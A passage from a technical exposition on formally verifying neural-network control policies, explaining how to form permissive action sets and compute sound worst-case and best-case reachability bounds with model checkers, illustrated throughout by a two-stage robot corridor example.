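If the verifier finds such an input, action a goes into the set. If it proves that none exists, the user can leave action a out. If it runs out of time, the user must include action a because the verifier has not ruled it out.

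Finding the exact answer is NP-hard, and the worst-case running time of exact methods grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods compute an interval for each score that is certain to contain all its values over the region, but the interval may be wider than necessary. Suppose that in stage 2 of the corridor the intervals are 0.85 to 0.97 for a, 0.70 to 0.88 for b, and 0.40 to 0.60 for c. The user can leave out c because its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of a. The intervals of a and b overlap, so b stays in, even though there may be no input for which b scores higher. Splitting the region into smaller parts and repeating the calculation gives tighter intervals and may settle whether b can be left out. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows how to compute the lower end of such an interval for each action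 from linear bounds on the network's layers.

Random sampling can reduce the verifier's work, because any action that turns up in a sample goes straight into the set and the verifier only has to check the rest.

Another approach changes the policy so that its action sets are easier to calculate. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, add random noise to the observation many times, average the network's scores for each action, and take the action with the highest average. These averages cannot change abruptly when the observation changes a little. Let Q₁ ≥ Q₂ ≥ Q₃ … be the averaged scores in a state, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let σ be the standard deviation of the added noise. As long as the disturbance is smaller than

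r_k = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(Q₁) − Φ⁻¹(Q_{k+1})),

the policy can only pick one of the k actions with the highest averages. (Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.) If the averaged scores in stage 2 happen to be 0.95, 0.8 and 0.5, and σ is 0.1, then r₁ = 0.05 × (1.645 − 0.842) ≈ 0.040 and r₂ = 0.05 × (1.645 − 0) ≈ 0.082. A disturbance of less than 0.040 leaves the action set at {a}, one of less than 0.082 allows at most {a, b}, and a larger one requires all three actions.

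This result applies only to the averaged policy, so the deployed system has to do the same averaging before every action. The averages are estimated from random samples, so the radius holds only at a chosen confidence level, and the chance of an error somewhere grows with the number of states. If each of 252 states has an independent 1 percent chance of a wrong set, the chance that at least one is wrong is 92 percent. For 95 percent confidence that all the sets are correct, the error probability per state must be about 0.02 percent.

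Sometimes each set contains only one action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) reports settings, for example in the video game Pong, in which every action was guaranteed to stay the same. The disturbance then has no effect, and the exact value still applies. Otherwise, the analysis has to follow every possible action. Wu and colleagues do this for deterministic environments by searching a tree of all possible runs. With two possible actions in each of 20 steps, the tree already contains 2^20 runs, or about a million. A model checker avoids this tree by working state by state, and it can also handle environments with chance.

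*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) skips the action sets and directly bounds the total reward of policies smoothed with noise. In its experiments, training for more risk aversion raised the guaranteed level of performance up to a point, then lowered it because the policies became too cautious. However, a bound on the reward does not bound the probability of a particular event such as a crash.

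If two disturbances can occur together, the user has to examine them together. Suppose a network picks c only if the image is too dark and the fuel reading is too low. Checking the camera and the gauge separately gives {a} each time, so the union is also {a}, but the correct set is {a, c}.

### Near-ties

The network's score for an action is often an estimate of its value, the total reward to expect after taking it. If two actions have almost the same value, it may be sensible to allow both. The usual definition has a margin δ:

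τ(s) = {a : Q(s, a) ≥ max_b Q(s, b) − δ}

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s. A network trained by deep Q-learning outputs this value for every action, so one query per state is enough to form the set.

Near-tie sets are mainly useful when a person makes the final choice. Milani Fard and Pineau had medical advice systems in mind, where a doctor may know about side effects, costs or a patient's wishes that the reward does not include. In a web navigation experiment, people who received hints based on such sets did better than both people without hints and the computer alone. The sets also help with rounding errors, such as those from compressing the network to run on cheaper hardware. If each score can be off by at most e, the best action's score can fall by e while another's rises by e, so a margin of δ = 2e includes every action that might score highest.

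A fixed margin matters more in some states than in others. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) argue that a loss acceptable for a healthy patient may be devastating for a sick one. A loss of 0.05 is minor if the chance of survival is 0.95, but it halves a chance of 0.10. They therefore prefer a relative margin, which keeps the value above a fixed share of the optimum, such as 95 percent. A relative margin works only if values cannot be negative.

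One study applied a relative margin of 5 percent to sepsis treatment, using records of 20,940 patients and 25 combinations of doses of two drugs. Half of the states had more than one acceptable treatment, and healthier patients had more acceptable treatments on average. In some states, the highest doses of both drugs counted as nearly equivalent to no treatment. The paper suggests that these patients were so ill that the choice made little difference to their survival. The reward depended only on survival, so it did not account for the side effects of high doses.

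The simplest alternative to a margin is to allow the k actions with the highest values. This guarantees the person a choice, but it doesn't account for how far apart the values are. With k = 2, the second stage of the corridor allows {a, b}, and it would still allow both if b succeeded with probability 0.51 instead of 0.8.

A small margin in every state does not guarantee a small loss overall. In the corridor, let an action's value be the highest possible probability of reaching the goal after taking it. The values of a and b are 0.95 and 0.8 in stage 2, and 0.9025 and 0.76 in stage 1. With a margin of 0.15, both sets are {a, b}. A user who always picks b reaches the goal with probability 0.64, which is 0.2625 below the optimum and well outside the margin. This happens because b's value in stage 1 is only achieved if the user picks the best action in stage 2, which the sets don't require.

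If the robot can also wait, the worst case falls to 0, because a robot that waits every time never reaches the goal. Even a margin of 0 allows waiting in stage 1. The robot can still pick action a afterwards, so waiting once does no harm and has the same value as a, 0.9025. Tang and colleagues warn that sets based on optimal future behaviour can include arbitrarily bad actions, and on a frozen lake of 64 squares such sets broke the margin they were meant to keep. To keep the worst case above a requirement, the method that builds the sets has to account for the choices in later states.

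The model checker's bounds are still correct for these sets, because they cover every combination of choices. They are correct even if the network's value estimates are poor, since the estimates only decide which actions are in the sets, and the probabilities come from the model. But the bounds require that the person always picks from the list. When Tang and colleagues estimated the value of their treatment policy from patient records, they assumed that 1 percent of decisions would go against the recommendation. Their data cover up to 72 hours in four-hour steps, which allows up to 18 decisions. With a 1 percent chance at each of 18 decisions, the chance of at least one treatment that is not on the list is 17 percent.

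### All actions that a stochastic policy might take

For a network that draws its action at random, the obvious action set contains every action with a positive probability:

τ(s) = {a : π(a | s) > 0}

In practice this set usually contains every action. Most such networks turn their scores z into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b), with the sum over all actions b

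The exponential function is always positive, so a softmax network gives every action a positive probability, however low its score, unless the probability is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. With scores of 10, 0 and 0 for the corridor's three actions, the network picks action a with probability 0.9999 and b and c with probability 0.000045 each, so all three are in the set. The bounds are therefore 0.25 and 0.9025, the full range for the corridor, as they would be for any other softmax network. But this network reaches the goal with probability 0.9024, whereas one with three equal scores picks at random and succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625.

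If the action probabilities are known, it is better to weight the actions by them and compute the exact value, as Gross and Spieker do. The set of possible actions is useful when the probabilities may change after the check. For example, many programs divide the scores by a temperature before they apply the softmax. A higher temperature makes the choice more random but leaves the set unchanged, so the bounds hold for every temperature. If the program gives forbidden actions a probability of exactly zero, the set is smaller and the bounds are more informative.

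Tang and colleagues mention sets that contain only actions whose probability exceeds a threshold, but object that such a threshold has no clear connection to how good the actions are. A more serious problem is that leaving out unlikely actions can make the bounds invalid. Suppose a network picks a with probability 0.96 and c with probability 0.04 in both stages, and the threshold is 0.05. The sets then contain only a, and both bounds are 0.9025. But the network passes each stage with probability 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.932, so it reaches the goal with a probability of about 0.869, which is below the lower bound.

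One remedy is to build the threshold into the deployed program so that it never takes the unlikely actions. If that is not possible, the user can widen the bounds. If the omitted actions have a total probability of at most η in each state, and a run has at most T decisions, the chance that the network ever takes one of them is at most T · η. The true probability can therefore lie outside the computed interval by at most T · η. In the example, T · η = 2 × 0.04 = 0.08, which lowers the worst case from 0.9025 to 0.8225, below the true value of 0.869. The same correction works for a doctor who occasionally departs from the list. It is useful only for short runs or very unlikely actions, since with η = 0.04 it reaches 1 after 25 decisions.

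## Computing the best-case and worst-case values

Once the user has decided how to form the action sets, the program can build the induced MDP from the initial state, as it did the Markov chain of a single network. But it now adds the transitions of every action in τ(s) and labels each transition with its action. For the corridor with the set {a, b} in both stages, the induced MDP has all four states and 10 of the original 14 transitions. Gross and colleagues build the induced MDP this way in COOL-MC and use Storm to compute the minimal and maximal values.

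### Why no compliant policy can leave the interval

Four compliant policies in this corridor always make the same choice in the same stage. They reach the goal with probability 0.9025 (a, then a), 0.76 (a, then b, or the reverse) and 0.64 (b, then b). Larger models have too many such policies to list. A model with 252 states and two allowed actions in each has 2^252 of them, a number with 76 digits. Testing a random sample does not give a bound, because the sample may miss the best policy. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) point out this limitation in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, where they simulate randomly drawn policies in models too large for other methods.

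There are also infinitely many compliant policies that choose at random, remember earlier events or pick a different action each time they return to a state. The guarantee covers all of them:

min Pr(F goal) ≤ Pr^π(F goal) ≤ max Pr(F goal) for every compliant policy π

The proof counts the steps that remain. Let M_k(s) be the number that results from the following rule. With no steps left, M₀(s) is 1 if s is a goal state and 0 otherwise. With k + 1 steps left, M_{k+1}(s) is again 1 in a goal state, and elsewhere it is the highest average of M_k over the next states that any allowed action gives:

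M_{k+1}(s) = max Σ P(s, a, s′) · M_k(s′), over all a in τ(s)

No compliant policy can reach the goal from s within k steps with a probability above M_k(s). This is obvious for k = 0, and if it holds for k, it also holds for k + 1. A compliant policy with k + 1 steps left takes an allowed action from s and arrives in some state s′ with k steps left. It must still pick allowed actions from there, whatever it remembers about the first step, so its chance of reaching the goal from s′ is at most M_k(s′). Its chance from s is therefore at most M_{k+1}(s), whichever allowed action it takes. If it picks its action at random, its chance is an average over those actions, so the same bound holds. As k grows, the chance of reaching the goal within k steps approaches the chance of ever reaching it, so the limit of M_k is an upper bound for every compliant policy. The same argument with "min" in place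 of "max" gives the lower bound.

The bounds apply only if the transition probabilities are the same whatever made the network choose its action. For example, if damp both blurs the camera and makes the floor slippery, the robot will pick b mostly on slippery floors, where b's probability of success may be below 0.8.

The original network is one of the compliant policies if each set contains the action it takes on a correct reading. This holds for all the sets described so far except those from feature remapping, which replaces the network's action with the one for a false reading. In the other cases, a fuel level belongs to its own group, an undisturbed observation lies within every noise radius, and the highest-scoring action is within any margin of itself. A network that samples its actions at random is a randomised compliant policy if the sets contain all its possible actions. When the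 network is compliant, its exact value, computed on its Markov chain, must lie inside the interval, so a value outside it indicates an error in the sets or the software.

For plain reachability, memoryless policies, which choose based only on the current state, attain both ends of the interval. When the robot returns to a state, its prospects are the same as before, so it gains nothing by choosing differently. Dräger and colleagues use the same fact for permissive policies. If some policy with memory violates a requirement on reachability or expected total reward, some memoryless policy does too.

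A step limit changes this. Suppose the robot is in stage 2 with two steps left, and can also creep forward, which reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it where it is. Always choosing a succeeds with probability 0.95, and always creeping succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Creeping first and then choosing a if necessary succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975, more than either. This policy has to depend on the number of steps left, because it makes different choices in the same state. The model checker computes the value 0.975 by applying the rule for M_k exactly twice. A network whose only input is the stage cannot reach this value, so for such a network the upper bound is valid but slightly too high. A network with a faulty sensor might reach it if the reading changes between the two steps.

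### The two optimality equations

Without a step limit, the two values solve a pair of equations. For the worst case of reaching the goal,

x(s) = 1 if s is a goal state

x(s) = 0 if some compliant policy never reaches the goal from s

x(s) = min Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) over all a in τ(s), otherwise

and for the best case,

y(s) = 1 if s is a goal state

y(s) = 0 if no allowed path leads from s to the goal

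y(s) = max Σ P(s, a, s′) · y(s′) over all a in τ(s), otherwise

They differ from the equations of a Markov chain only in the minimum and maximum. The corridor with {a, b} in both stages can be solved from the end:

x(stage 2) = min(0.95, 0.8) = 0.8

x(stage 1) = min(0.95 × 0.8, 0.8 × 0.8) = min(0.76, 0.64) = 0.64

y(stage 2) = max(0.95, 0.8) = 0.95

y(stage 1) = max(0.95 × 0.95, 0.8 × 0.95) = max(0.9025, 0.76) = 0.9025

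The probability of reaching the goal is 0.64 in the worst case and 0.9025 in the best case, a gap of 0.2625. Since every run ends at the goal or in a crash, the probability of a crash lies between 0.0975 and 0.36. A robot that flips a fair coin between a and b passes each stage with probability 0.875 and reaches the goal with probability 0.766, which is well between the worst and best cases.

### Value iteration and the danger of stopping early

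Most models contain loops, so there is no last state to work backwards from. Value iteration, which goes back to Richard Bellman, instead starts with a guess, usually 1 for the goal and 0 for every other state. It then repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation to all states. For the corridor's worst case, the first round gives 0.8 in stage 2 and 0 in stage 1, the second gives 0.64 in stage 1, and the third changes nothing. After k rounds, the values are the lowest or highest probabilities of reaching the goal within k steps. They rise towards the true values but may never reach them.

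The program therefore has to stop at some point, usually when no value changes by more than a small tolerance in one round. The remaining error can still be much larger than the tolerance. Suppose the robot's wheels spin in stage 2, so that each step leaves it in place with probability 0.9999, takes it to the goal with probability 0.000095 and crashes it with probability 0.000005. The robot will eventually crash with probability 0.000005 / 0.0001 = 0.05. Value iteration starts with an estimate of 0 and raises it by 0.000005 in the first round and by less in each later one. With a tolerance of one in a million, it stops after about 16,000 rounds at 0.04. The error is 0.01, ten thousand times the tolerance, so a requirement that the crash probability be at most 0.045 would seem to hold when it does not.

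PRISM and Storm have both made this mistake. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran them on a small MDP whose maximal probability is 0.75. With a tolerance of one in a million, both returned 0.7248. A tolerance a hundred times stricter gave 0.7497, but a user can't tell from the output how far off either number is.

Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) constructed a harder case in *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*. It has two chains of states, one ending in the target and the other in a dead end. One action moves a single state along the chain but returns to the start half the time. A second action jumps to the end of the chain, where the target and the dead end are equally likely. The true minimal and maximal probabilities of reaching the target are 1/3 and 2/3. With chains of length 20, plain value iteration in the model checkers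 Storm and mcsta returned 0.247 and 0.500.

Iteration from 0 approaches the value from below, so all these errors make the result too low. A worst case that is too low is merely pessimistic when the value measures reaching a goal, but when it measures crashing, the policy looks safer than it is.

### Methods that enclose the value

Interval iteration, which Quatmann and Katoen credit to Haddad and Monmege, runs value iteration twice. One run starts at 0 and rises, and the other starts at 1 and falls. States whose value is certain, such as the goal and the crash state, keep that value in both runs. The true value always lies between the two runs, so the bounds are sound even if a user interrupts the program. If the program stops when the runs are less than 2ε apart and returns the midpoint, the error is less than ε.

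For the robot with spinning wheels, the distance between the two runs after k rounds is 0.9999^k. This distance falls below two in a million after about 131,000 rounds, eight times as many as value iteration took to reach its wrong answer. On the MDP with the value 0.75, interval iteration in PRISM and Storm needed roughly 300,000 rounds but gave correct results.

Sound value iteration, the method of Quatmann and Katoen, usually needs fewer rounds. It keeps two numbers for each undecided state: the probability x_k(s) of having reached the target within k steps, and the probability y_k(s) of still being undecided after k steps. Take a Markov chain first, and let p be the highest true value of any undecided state. From that state, a run either reaches the target within k steps or is then in some undecided state, whose value is at most p. Hence p ≤ x_k + y_k · p, which gives

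p ≤ x_k / (1 − y_k).

The largest of these ratios over all undecided states is an upper bound u on all their values, and the smallest is a lower bound ℓ. The true value from the initial state s₀ then satisfies

x_k(s₀) + y_k(s₀) · ℓ ≤ Pr(F target) ≤ x_k(s₀) + y_k(s₀) · u.

For the spinning wheels, a single round gives x₁ = 0.000005 and y₁ = 0.9999. Only one state is undecided, so both bounds equal 0.000005 / (1 − 0.9999) = 0.05, which is the exact answer. On a Markov chain similar to the MDP with slow convergence, Quatmann and Katoen reach 0.75 after three rounds.

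With several allowed actions, the choice that looks best depends on the current upper bound, u. An action that keeps the run going looks attractive while u is high but may not once u has fallen. The method therefore records how far u can fall before some choice would change, and does not lower it past that point. In one example, ignoring this limit would have produced an invalid upper bound of 0.29, below the true value of 0.5. On 130 benchmark problems, the method was about 20 percent faster than interval iteration on average, a much smaller gain than these examples suggest.

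Optimistic value iteration runs ordinary value iteration from below, adds a small margin to the result, and then does one more round of updates to test whether the new numbers are upper bounds. If no number rises, all of them are upper bounds. In the example, value iteration stopped at 0.04. The guess 0.040001 rises to 0.040002 in the next round, so it fails the test, and the program must continue from below with a stricter tolerance. The guess 0.051 falls to 0.0509999, which proves that the crash probability is at most 0.051. Hartmanns and colleagues describe this method as interval iteration with a better starting point.

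Two other methods, policy iteration and linear programming, are exact in principle. Policy iteration starts with any policy, computes its exact values, switches every state to the action that looks best under these values, and repeats until nothing changes. For the corridor's worst case, it might start with "a, then a". Under that policy's values, b gives less than a in both stages (0.8 instead of 0.95 in stage 2, and 0.76 instead of 0.9025 in stage 1), so both choices switch to b. The new policy has the value 0.64, and no further switch lowers it. Linear programming rewrites the optimality equation as a list of inequalities for a general-purpose solver. Implementations of either method that use ordinary rounded numbers are not exact. On the two-chain problem, Storm's policy iteration was correct only up to length 20, and the linear programming solvers failed beyond a maximum length that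 ranged from 18 to 34, depending on the solver. Storm's exact arithmetic gave correct results but took longer.

In 2018, both PRISM and Storm used plain value iteration by default and offered interval iteration as an option. Quatmann and Katoen added sound value iteration to Storm. Storm also has optimistic value iteration and an exact form of policy iteration. Hartmanns and colleagues compared these families of algorithms and found that none was best on every model, though they call value iteration, including the optimistic kind, a sensible default. For a safety bound, the user should explicitly select one of the sound methods.

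Rounding can make even a sound method's bounds wrong, because a computer stores only about 16 digits of each number and may round a lower bound up, above the true value. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) avoids this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

### An action that changes nothing

Suppose now that the robot's action set in stage 2 is {a, wait}, where "wait" leaves it in stage 2 with probability 1. The best case from there is still 0.95, and the worst case is 0, because the robot may wait forever. Without the line that sets some values to 0, the two equations for stage 2 are

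x = min(0.95, x) and y = max(0.95, y).

Every number from 0 to 0.95 solves the first equation, and every number from 0.95 to 1 solves the second. The true value is the smallest solution in both cases, and iteration from below finds it, while iteration from above gets stuck at the largest:

| Stage 2 | Starting at 0 | Starting at 1 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0, 0, 0, … | 1, 0.95, 0.95, … | 0 |
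| Best case | 0, 0.95, 0.95, … | 1, 1, 1, … | 0.95 |

Interval iteration would never finish here, because its two runs stay 0.95 apart in the first row and 0.05 apart in the second. A program that iterated only from above would report a worst case of 0.95 for a robot that may never reach the goal.

Computing the worst case starts with a graph search for the states from which some compliant policy can avoid the goal forever. The search begins with all states except the goal and repeatedly removes any state whose allowed actions each have some chance of leading out of the remaining set, until no more can be removed. Stage 2 stays in the set because waiting leads only back to stage 2. If stage 1 allows only a, it stays too, because a leads to either stage 2 or the crash state, which are both in the set. The states that remain get the value 0, which is the line that was missing from the equation.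 The equation for the minimum then has exactly one solution, so iteration from above and iteration from below must converge to the same values. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) rely on this uniqueness in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*.

This does not fix the best case. Some policy reaches the goal from stage 2, so the maximal value of stage 2 is not 0, and the equation still has many solutions. The cause is an end component, a set of states in which the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other by allowed actions. Stage 2 with the action "wait" is the smallest kind. Two rooms that the robot can move between without risk would form a larger one.

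All states of an end component have the same maximal value, because the agent can first go to whichever state has the best way out. The model checker can therefore replace the component with a single state that keeps only the actions leading out of it. In the corridor, this removes "wait" from stage 2 and keeps action a. The equation becomes y = 0.95, and iteration from above reaches this value in one round. Finding the end components requires only the model's graph, not its probabilities.

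The two repairs are not interchangeable. If the program removed "wait" before computing the minimum, it would report a worst case of 0.95 in stage 2 instead of 0, which is the error the program is meant to prevent. Computing the minimum does not require collapsing end components once the zero states have their values. A policy could stay forever in any end component without a goal state, so the graph search has already given all of that component's states the value 0.

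The loop also causes a problem when a user wants to see the policy that achieves a bound. Under the correct best-case values, both a and "wait" are worth 0.95, so a program that picks any action with the highest value might return the policy that waits forever. The program must pick a highest-value action that also makes progress towards the goal.

### Expected total reward

A user may want bounds on the expected time, fuel or cost of a run instead of a probability. Each action then has a reward r(s, a), which can stand for a cost, and the equation adds it at every step:

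x(s) = min or max of r(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) over all a in τ(s)

The value is 0 in the target states. As with reachability, memoryless policies attain both extremes. Suppose that a and b take one minute each and the run ends at the goal or in a crash. From stage 2, the run takes one more minute. From stage 1, the expected time is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 minutes with b and 1 + 0.95 = 1.95 minutes with a. Action b gives the shortest expected run even though it crashes more often, so a "best case" for time is a poor measure of safety.

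If the goal were the only target, the expected time would be infinite for every policy, because a crashed robot never reaches the goal. This is because the most common convention assigns infinite reward to a run that misses the target. Another convention counts only the reward collected along the way. The two conventions can give very different bounds for the same model. For example, if waiting in stage 2 is free, action a takes one minute, and the goal and the crash state are both targets again, the first convention gives a minimum of 1 and an infinite maximum, since a robot that waits forever never reaches a target. The second gives a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

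When waiting adds nothing to the total, iteration from below can get stuck at a wrong value, whereas for reachability this happened to iteration from above. The equation for the minimum is x = min(1, x), so iteration from 0 stays at 0, although the true value under the first convention is 1.

Iteration from above is harder to start for an expected cost than for a probability, because an expected cost has no natural upper limit such as 1. Quatmann and Katoen describe a solution by Baier and colleagues, who bound the expected number of visits to each state and multiply this bound by the reward there. In the corridor without waiting, the robot visits each stage at most once, so 2 minutes is a safe starting value. Sound value iteration needs no such starting value.

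Many guarantees for total reward, including those of Dräger and colleagues, also assume that rewards are never negative and that the maximum is finite. With negative rewards, a loop could alternately earn and lose one point, and the total would have no definite value. A user who wants to bound a training reward that includes penalties has to check these assumptions, and also whether training discounted the reward by giving later rewards less weight. Discounting makes the errors of value iteration shrink by a fixed factor in each round, so a small change between rounds does imply a small error. Hartmanns and colleagues note that verification normally works without discounting, so it needs the more careful stopping rules.

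### Certificates

All of this assumes that the model checker has no bugs. Chatterjee and colleagues have Storm produce a certificate with its result. The certificate is a set of numbers that a much simpler program can check. For an upper bound on a reachability probability, it needs only one number per state. The checker updates every number once, using exact fractions. If no number rises, all of them are valid upper bounds. Optimistic value iteration uses the same test.

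For the corridor's best case with {a, b} in both stages, someone might claim upper bounds of 0.96 for stage 2 and 0.92 for stage 1. One round of updates gives max(0.95, 0.8) = 0.95 for stage 2 and max(0.95 × 0.96, 0.8 × 0.96) = 0.912 for stage 1. Neither value exceeds its claimed bound, so the bounds are correct, though slightly loose. If the claimed bound for stage 2 were 0.94, the update would raise it to 0.95, and the checker would reject the claim.

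For a lower bound on the worst case, the certificate must also contain a rank for each state, with rank 0 for the goal, because the corresponding test alone can accept a false claim. With the set {a, wait} in stage 2, the false claim that the robot reaches the goal with probability at least 0.9 would pass, because min(0.95, 0.9) = 0.9, which is no lower than the claimed value. The certificate must therefore give every state with a positive bound a finite rank, and each allowed action in that state must have some chance of leading to a state of lower rank. "Wait" leads only back to stage 2, which has the same rank, so the checker rejects the claim. Without "wait", the ranks 1 for stage 2 and 2 for stage 1 meet the condition. For a lower bound on the best case, only one action in each state needs a chance of leading to a lower rank, but that action must also support the claimed value.

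Chatterjee and colleagues tested this on a large collection of benchmark models with a time limit of 15 minutes. Two of their methods, exact policy iteration and a carefully rounded form of interval iteration, together solved and certified 396 of 447 problems. Interval iteration with ordinary rounding produced many invalid certificates, because tiny rounding errors often break the strict conditions even when the reported value is nearly right. The checks also uncovered bugs in the new code during development.

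Producing a certificate typically made exact policy iteration take at most twice as long, and interval iteration 1.5 to 4 times as long. Producing one usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, and usually ran out of time for models with more than ten million. The group wrote a separate checker and proved it correct with Isabelle/HOL, a program for machine-checked proofs. The checker usually handles models with a million states within 30 seconds.

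The proof covers the numbers for a given MDP, but not the conversion of the PRISM file into that MDP or the reading and writing of the files in between. For a neural network, it also doesn't cover the earlier queries and the action sets. If b is missing from the set in stage 2, the checker will accept a valid certificate for the wrong interval.

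## How the bounds widen as more actions are allowed

An interval can be correct but too wide to show whether a network meets its requirement. With the set {a, b} in both stages, the corridor robot reaches the goal with probability between 0.64 and 0.9025. A user who requires 0.8 cannot tell whether the robot passes, even if its true success probability is 0.9. Intervals widen because the losses from single bad actions add up over a run and because action sets allow combinations of choices that the network would never make.

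### Why a larger set never narrows the interval

Take two permissive policies τ and τ′ with τ(s) ⊆ τ′(s) in every state s. Every policy that complies with τ also complies with τ′, so the minimum cannot rise and the maximum cannot fall:

min over τ′ ≤ min over τ ≤ max over τ ≤ max over τ′

The bounds are monotonic, meaning that allowing more actions widens them or leaves them unchanged. The proof does not depend on the network or the property, so the result also holds for step limits and expected costs.

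The sets are largest when they contain every available action. The interval is then the full range and describes only the environment, as it did for the softmax networks in the corridor. Gross and Spieker likewise say that the values they computed on whole MDPs are bounds and do not reflect how the trained policy performs.

| Set in stage 1 | Set in stage 2 | Worst case | Best case | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
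| {a} | {a} | 0.9025 | 0.9025 | 0 |
| {a} | {a, b} | 0.76 | 0.9025 | 0.1425 |
| {a, b} | {a, b} | 0.64 | 0.9025 | 0.2625 |
| {a, b} | {a, b, c} | 0.40 | 0.9025 | 0.5025 |
| {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} | 0.25 | 0.9025 | 0.6525 |

The best case does not change, because the best action, a, is in every set. For a network that always picks b, adding a to both sets instead raises the best case from 0.64 to 0.9025 and leaves the worst case at 0.64.

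Some extra actions change neither bound. To check whether a new action lowers the worst case in a state, the user can average the current worst-case values over the states the action leads to. The worst case falls if this average is below the state's own worst-case value and stays the same if it is above. For example, the worst case in stage 2 with {a, b} is 0.8. Adding c lowers it, since c gives 0.5, but adding an action that succeeds with probability 0.9 changes neither bound. If the average equals the state's worst-case value, the worst case can still fall. "Wait" leads back to stage 2, so its average is exactly 0.8, yet adding it lowers the worst case to 0.

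### Longer corridors

Now let the corridor have n stages, with {a, b} as the set of allowed actions in each. The best case is 0.95^n, which is also the value of the always-a network, and the worst case is 0.8^n. The last column of the table divides the gap between these two bounds by the width of the full range, 0.95^n − 0.5^n.

| Stages | Best case | Worst case | Gap | Share of the full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
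| 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.9025 | 0.64 | 0.2625 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.774 | 0.328 | 0.446 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.107 | 0.491 | 82% |
| 20 | 0.358 | 0.012 | 0.347 | 97% |
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.00001 | 0.077 | 99.98% |

The gap grows to a peak of 0.496 at nine stages, then shrinks to 0.077 at fifty, about half the gap for a single stage. This small gap does not make the interval informative. It arises because even the always-a network rarely gets through fifty stages, so its value is close to 0. The worst case is already close to 0, so allowing c as well would hardly change it.

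The share of the full range avoids this problem because it rises with every stage. At fifty stages it is so close to 100 percent that the bounds are almost as wide as they would be if the sets contained every action. The ratio of the worst case to the network's value also changes steadily. It is (0.8 / 0.95)^n, so each additional stage reduces it by about 16 percent.

### Where the loss arises

The difference between a network's value and the worst case can be split up state by state. Let V(s) be the probability that the network reaches the goal from state s, and let ω be a memoryless policy that attains the worst case. The loss from one deviation in s is what the robot gives up if it takes the action ω(s) once and then lets the network take over again:

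d(s) = V(s) − Σ P(s, ω(s), s′) · V(s′)

Let N(s) be the expected number of visits to s under ω. Then

V(s₀) − worst case = Σ N(s) · d(s), over all states s in which the run has not ended.

To see why, let ω choose the first k actions of a run and the network choose the rest. For k = 0, the robot succeeds with probability V(s₀). Each time k rises by one, this probability falls by the average of d(s) over the states the robot may be in when ω makes the additional choice. As k grows, the probability approaches the worst case, in which ω makes every choice. The total drop is the sum over all states s of d(s) times the expected number of visits to s under ω.

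For the always-a network in two stages, the policy ω always picks b:

| State | Visits under ω | Loss from one deviation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 1 | 0.9025 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.1425 | 0.1425 |
| Stage 2 | 0.8 | 0.95 − 0.8 = 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Total | | | 0.2625 |

The total equals the gap between the best and worst cases, 0.9025 − 0.64 = 0.2625, because the network already attains the best case. In general, the total covers only the part of the gap below the network's own value, which is 0 for the always-b network.

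A long run in which each deviation loses a little can therefore lose as much in total as a short run in which each loses a lot. If no deviation loses more than d, the total loss is at most d times the expected length of a run under ω. In the corridor, this bound is 0.15 × 1.8 = 0.27 for two stages, just above the true loss of 0.2625. For ten stages it is 0.67, compared with a true loss of 0.491.

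The contributions do not measure how much the user would gain by repairing one state. Forbidding b in stage 1 raises the worst case from 0.64 to 0.76. This gain of 0.12 is smaller than stage 1's contribution of 0.1425 because the robot then reaches stage 2 more often, so b does more damage there. In the ten-stage corridor, the first stage contributes 0.095 and the last 0.020, but forbidding b in any single stage raises the worst case by the same 0.020.

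A contribution can also be negative. The network may perform better on an alternative route than on the one it chose, but that route may lead past a cliff where another allowed action is fatal. Taking the alternative route once and then following the network is an improvement, and the loss comes from the fatal action at the cliff.

The formula requires that runs under ω end with probability 1. Suppose the network always picks a, and the set in stage 2 is {a, wait}. From stage 2, the network succeeds with probability 0.95, but the worst case is 0, because ω waits forever. Waiting once and then continuing with the network doesn't lower the probability of success, so d(stage 2) = 0. The formula would multiply an infinite number of visits by a loss of 0 and fail to account for the drop of 0.95.

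### Combinations that the network would never choose

Even a deviation that would greatly worsen performance matters only if the system can make it. A model checker may count deviations that the system cannot make, because the checker chooses from each set of allowed actions separately.

Suppose a robot has to fetch a key and then open a door, and there is one key and one door on the left and one of each on the right. A key opens the door on its own side with probability 0.9 and never opens the other one. The network receives a reading of 0 or 1, which stays the same for the whole run and is unknown to the tester. It takes the left key to the left door if the reading is 0, and the right key to the right door if the reading is 1, so the robot succeeds with probability 0.9 in either case.

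To form the action sets, the tester queries the network with both readings in every state. At the start this gives {left key, right key}. When the robot is holding the left key, the network picks the left door if the reading is 0 and the right door if it is 1, so the set is {left door, right door}. It is the same for the right key. The bounds are then

worst case = min(0.9, 0) = 0 and best case = max(0.9, 0) = 0.9.

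The worst-case policy takes the left key to the right door. That would require a reading of 0 for the first choice and 1 for the second, but the reading is fixed. The sets record what the network may do in each state, but not which reading led to which action, so they lose the connection between the two choices. The interval is still valid, and the worst case of 0 could occur if the reading were able to change on the way to the door.

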